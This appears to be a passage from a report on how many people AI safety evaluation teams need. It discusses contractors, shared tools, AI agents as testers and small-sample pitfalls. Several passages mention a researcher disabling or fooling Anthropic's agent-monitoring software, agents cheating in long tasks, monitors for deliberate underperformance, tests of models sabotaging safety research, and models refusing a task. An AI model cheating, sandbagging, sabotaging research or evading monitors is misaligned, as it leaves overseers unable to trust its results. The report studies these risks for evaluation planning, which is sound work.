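Contractors are most useful when several models arrive at the same time. They are less useful for covering specialist skills, because a contractor who leaves after each project takes that knowledge with them. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) says METR moved some of its strongest infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs, presumably to keep what they knew.

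Contractors also come from the same small pool as employees. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story, quotes METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as saying that talent, not money, limits METR's growth. METR had 35 people in August 2026 and offered salaries of up to $503,000. It also has a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss of control, and it lists AISI as a partner. If a serious incident led both to call on METR in the same week, they would compete for the same few people.

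Shared software saves work that every team would otherwise repeat. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, and at least one government unit uses Hawk, METR's platform for running evaluations on a large scale. AISI has also released Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an agent did, and optstop, which ends a set of runs once the estimate is precise enough. If such tools cut a test from 48 person-weeks to 36, a team testing 24 models would need about 20 people instead of 26, though the minimum of twelve specialists would stay the same.

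However, teams using the same software can make the same mistake. If a fault in Inspect marked some failed attacks as successes, two institutes could confirm each other's alarming result and both be wrong. For the most important findings, a second team should use different software or read a sample of the records by hand.

Reviewing a developer's own tests can save even more time, because the evaluator doesn't have to write the tasks or pay for the runs. METR, for example, has reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research. But a reviewer may miss what the company never looked for. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic, with access to its internal systems, disabled or fooled the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered his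 or her notes and brainstorming, so a current model would find this very hard.

That project needed one person and unusual access. METR's assessment of four companies also needed a good deal of work by people outside METR's headcount. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks staff at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for their "substantial effort" in working out the process. A funder who matched METR's headcount without that help would probably get less done.

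### AI agents as testers

AI agents could change the staffing model more than any other substitute. The best evidence on their research ability comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measures how well a model designs experiments and learns from the results. The model proposes each experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries it out. *TasteVal* has eight open-ended AI research tasks, each limited to 40 hours on one specialised chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

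Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. An average run cost $282, compared with an expert's $9,123, most of which was presumably salary. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so any estimate of how much work agents can save will soon be out of date.

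A model's weak points matter as much to a safety team as its average performance. The strongest human experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much the result varied, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely did this. A safety tester who skips this step may report noise as a dangerous new ability. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 also refused to attempt one of the eight tasks, and refusals could be a bigger obstacle in tests of hacking or biological weapons.

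The tasks also suited the models, because each had a reliable score that took less than ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two older models on four tasks, the models' efficiency roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. There is no similarly quick, reliable score for whether a model is deceiving its users. Jaffe and Sherburn found no invented method in 540 of the models' submissions, but the human experts didn't produce one either, so this is weak evidence that people are more original.

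Designing a new safety test seems to be harder for models than improving a score. METR asked models to design evaluations for its researchers, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Researchers also disagree with each other about which work is worth doing. Anthropic built a benchmark from safety researchers' preferences between research proposals and estimates that other researchers agree with its answers only 77% of the time. But differences in taste alone would not explain why METR's researchers rejected every evaluation.

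Coding assistants write better tests for AI agents when an expert tells them how. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) asked coding assistants to write tests for 20 ordinary AI agents, such as travel assistants. Some assistants planned sensible criteria but then wrote code that only counted keywords. With instructions and templates that captured experts' knowledge, 65% of the tests ran and gave meaningful results the first time, up from 17.5%. Newer models would probably do better, but the other 35% of the tests still needed repair, and somebody had to write the instructions.

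Agents can also read test records, a job that takes up much of an evaluator's time. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, four AI judges each agreed with human markers more than 93% of the time. The judges in the international joint tests disagreed with people in about a quarter of cases, so accuracy depends heavily on the task.

A judge that is right 93% of the time still leaves people with a lot to check. Suppose a team has 10,000 records, 100 of which contain dangerous behaviour, and the judge is equally accurate on dangerous and harmless records. It flags 93 of the dangerous records, misses seven, and also flags 693 harmless ones. If a person needs ten minutes per record, checking the 786 flagged records takes about 131 hours, 92% less than the 1,667 hours needed to read all 10,000. To look for the seven it missed, people would also have to read a sample of the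 records it didn't flag.

Running more tests can use up most of that saving. If the team runs ten times as many because agents make them easier to run, checking the flagged records takes 1,310 hours, not much less than reading the original 10,000 records. The records are also getting longer. AISI found that giving agents more compute changes how capable they appear, so evaluators have reason to let them run for longer. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent took about 45 minutes to build a simple phone app and submit it to Apple. The whole test lasted ten days, cost about $1,000 and required five manual interventions.

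The hardest records to judge are those in which the model under test is trying to mislead the tester. METR found that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs on very long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes automated monitors that look for cheating and for models that deliberately underperform. In TasteVal, an AI auditor searched every run for cheating, and people confirmed each case it flagged. This division of work is sensible, but people who read only the flagged cases won't see what the auditor missed. An AI auditor may also share blind spots with the model under test if both come from the same developer. AISI has begun to test whether models would sabotage safety research, which is a risk for any team that gives them such work.

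In the staffing model, agents mainly reduce the workload. If they halve the person-weeks per AI model, a team testing 24 models needs 13 people instead of 26. The team could need 26 again if each model then produces twice as much behaviour that people have to examine. The floor should fall more slowly than the workload, because the team still needs people who can check the agents' work. An agent may know more biology than the team's last biologist, but if the biologist leaves, nobody on the team can tell when the agent is wrong.

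### Why the cases cannot reveal a threshold

Money, access and talent tend to grow together. AISI's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* advert describes the institute as the "largest and best-funded" team of its kind and mentions its work with frontier developers. Access attracts good candidates, and developers have more reason to share models with a team that has good people. If AISI does better work than an institute with thirty staff, any of these advantages could be the reason.

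Success also makes teams larger, as it may have done with British university departments. METR credits its recent hiring to generous donors and strong interest from candidates, and its published work probably helped attract both.

Six cases are also too few to establish a size threshold. Even if all six teams had faced the same task and only the two smallest had failed, the pattern could be due to chance. If size made no difference and exactly two teams failed, they would be the two smallest one time in fifteen. The real cases are harder to interpret because the teams had different tasks and most of the verdicts are mixed.

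Failed small teams leave few records, which can make small teams look better than they are. If forty teams of five start work and thirty close without publishing anything, a researcher who later surveys the field will find only the ten that finished work. The researcher might conclude that five people are usually enough, although three quarters of the teams failed. Growth can cause the opposite error. If the ten successful teams attract money and grow to thirty people each, a survey a few years later will find sound work only in large teams. A survey today would count AISI as a large team, although it began testing with far fewer people.

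An experiment could separate the effect of team size from that of the other advantages. A funder could randomly assign evaluators to teams of three, six and twelve, and give every team the same downloadable model, computing budget and two-week deadline. The organisers would first train the model to have several hidden faults, then count how many each team found and how many false alarms it raised. Ten teams of each size would take 210 people and 420 person-weeks, about as much staff time as nine of the tests in the workload calculation. The experiment would measure checking, timing and coverage, but it would be too short to show how teams cope with departures, and it would not test how they deal with a developer trying to keep the results private.
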